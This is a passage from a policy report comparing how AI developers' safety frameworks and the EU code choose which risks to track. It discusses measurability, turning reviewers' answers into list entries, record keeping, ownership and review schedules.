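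| Added since the start of 2025 | AI self-improvement, formerly part of a wider category | A separate threshold for misaligned AI | Manipulation |
| Dropped or demoted | Persuasion dropped, nuclear and radiological weapons moved to research | Nuclear and radiological weapons, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had covered | None in that version |

The companies disagree most clearly about persuasion. OpenAI dropped it in April 2025 because it didn't fit the criteria and, in the company's view, many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, which is also one of the four risks named in the European code. All three lists date from the same year, so the difference probably comes more from how each defined a risk worth tracking than from the evidence available.

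OpenAI later took up persuasion again because of legal requirements. In May 2026, it published a separate governance framework to show how it meets those requirements, and that framework covers harmful manipulation (OpenAI, 2026). The company still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but that document does not include manipulation among its tracked categories.

OpenAI's *critical* threshold for biology nearly describes the laboratory's agent. A model reaches it if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

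### The case for a few measurable risks

OpenAI believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and sets a high bar so that the worst risks get enough attention. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Anthropic similarly wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and handles other concerns through its usage rules and research on social effects.

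Measurement also lets a company act quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical hacking ability in an upcoming model. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert assessments. Without an agreed threshold, staff might have spent those days arguing about what counted as critical.

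But people usually can't measure a novel hazard when they first think of it, so a rule that admits only measurable risks to the main list will admit novel ones late. A company could also keep a risk off the list by not developing a test. OpenAI's research categories partly address this problem, since the company commits to working on tests for them, but they don't help with a hazard that nobody at the company has thought of. OpenAI's criteria for speed and permanence could also exclude slow harms, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read, even if the total damage was enormous.

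Requiring measurability can also narrow a category. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company will evaluate only AI research. It says that AI systems are probably strongest there and that their ability is easier to assess than in other fields. Ease of assessment is a good reason to start with AI research, but it doesn't show where the danger is greatest.

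Anthropic has also moved away from fixed levels. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy tied each capability level to required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Since February 2026, the policy has instead recommended that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow all its industry-wide recommendations if competitors don't. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, the same problem as when reviewers disagree. It aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports.

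There is little outside evidence on how hard the companies look for risks that aren't on their lists. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores the search for unknown risks separately when it rates company frameworks. In July 2025 it gave no company more than 35 per cent overall, but that total also covers many other parts of risk management. Such ratings depend mainly on what companies publish, so a company that searches thoroughly but writes little about it would score badly.

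### Turning answers into entries

An organisation can save work by turning useful answers to open questions into list entries. Suppose the laboratory's managers ask what customers could order and realise that the agent would make a poison. Their company could add an entry for "systems that do physical work to a stranger's instructions". The next reviewer with such a system would flag it without having to imagine someone ordering poison.

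In the invented example, which has 10 dangerous uses, the questions caught 2.8 that the list missed. If the organisation added entries for all of those cases, and the next year's dangerous uses were of the same kinds, the list alone would catch 88 per cent of them. The organisation would still need the questions to find new kinds.

The EU has such a process for exports of surveillance technology. When a member state requires a licence for an unlisted item, it normally shares the details with the others. If all of them agree that essentially identical sales should need a licence, the Commission publishes a description of the item. Member states must review the published descriptions at least once a year, and consider proposing the items for international control lists.

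Any country that disagrees can block publication. Article 9 is faster because a single country can put an item on its own national list for reasons of public security or human rights. The Commission then publishes that list.

American agencies are doing something similar with hiring software. The Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, includes a table that applies the definition of high-impact AI to common hiring uses. A manager with a common type of system can look it up there instead of working out again what "principal basis" means.

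GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. Lawmakers could therefore carry a gap in those frameworks into law, but they don't have to copy a company's omissions, as the European code's inclusion of manipulation shows.

The organisation has to record each answer, who gave it and what happened to the use afterwards, or nobody will know which answers deserve an entry on the list. Brookings had to match American uses by agency and name because some had no permanent identifier, so renaming a system could break the link with its earlier assessment. The European code requires companies to keep records of serious incidents for at least five years and to log how and why they change their frameworks.

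Somebody also has to be responsible for the list. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Regulators need someone responsible for it too. When the Code came out, the experts who had led the drafting warned that nobody at the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose models, was assigned to watch for new developments and work out how they affected the Office's work. They wanted a unit to do this and regular reviews of the Code, such as every two years.

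Without a fixed date, the owner can always put off the review. OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically" or when it learns something significant. Companies that follow the European code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable.

At each review, the owner should count how many uses each entry flagged and how many of those were dangerous. Otherwise the list tends to keep growing, because people find it easier to add an entry after a scare than to delete one and take the blame if something goes wrong. For example, the entry for physical work done on a stranger's instructions would also flag a print shop's ordering system. After a few such false alarms, the owner could narrow the entry to systems that handle hazardous materials.
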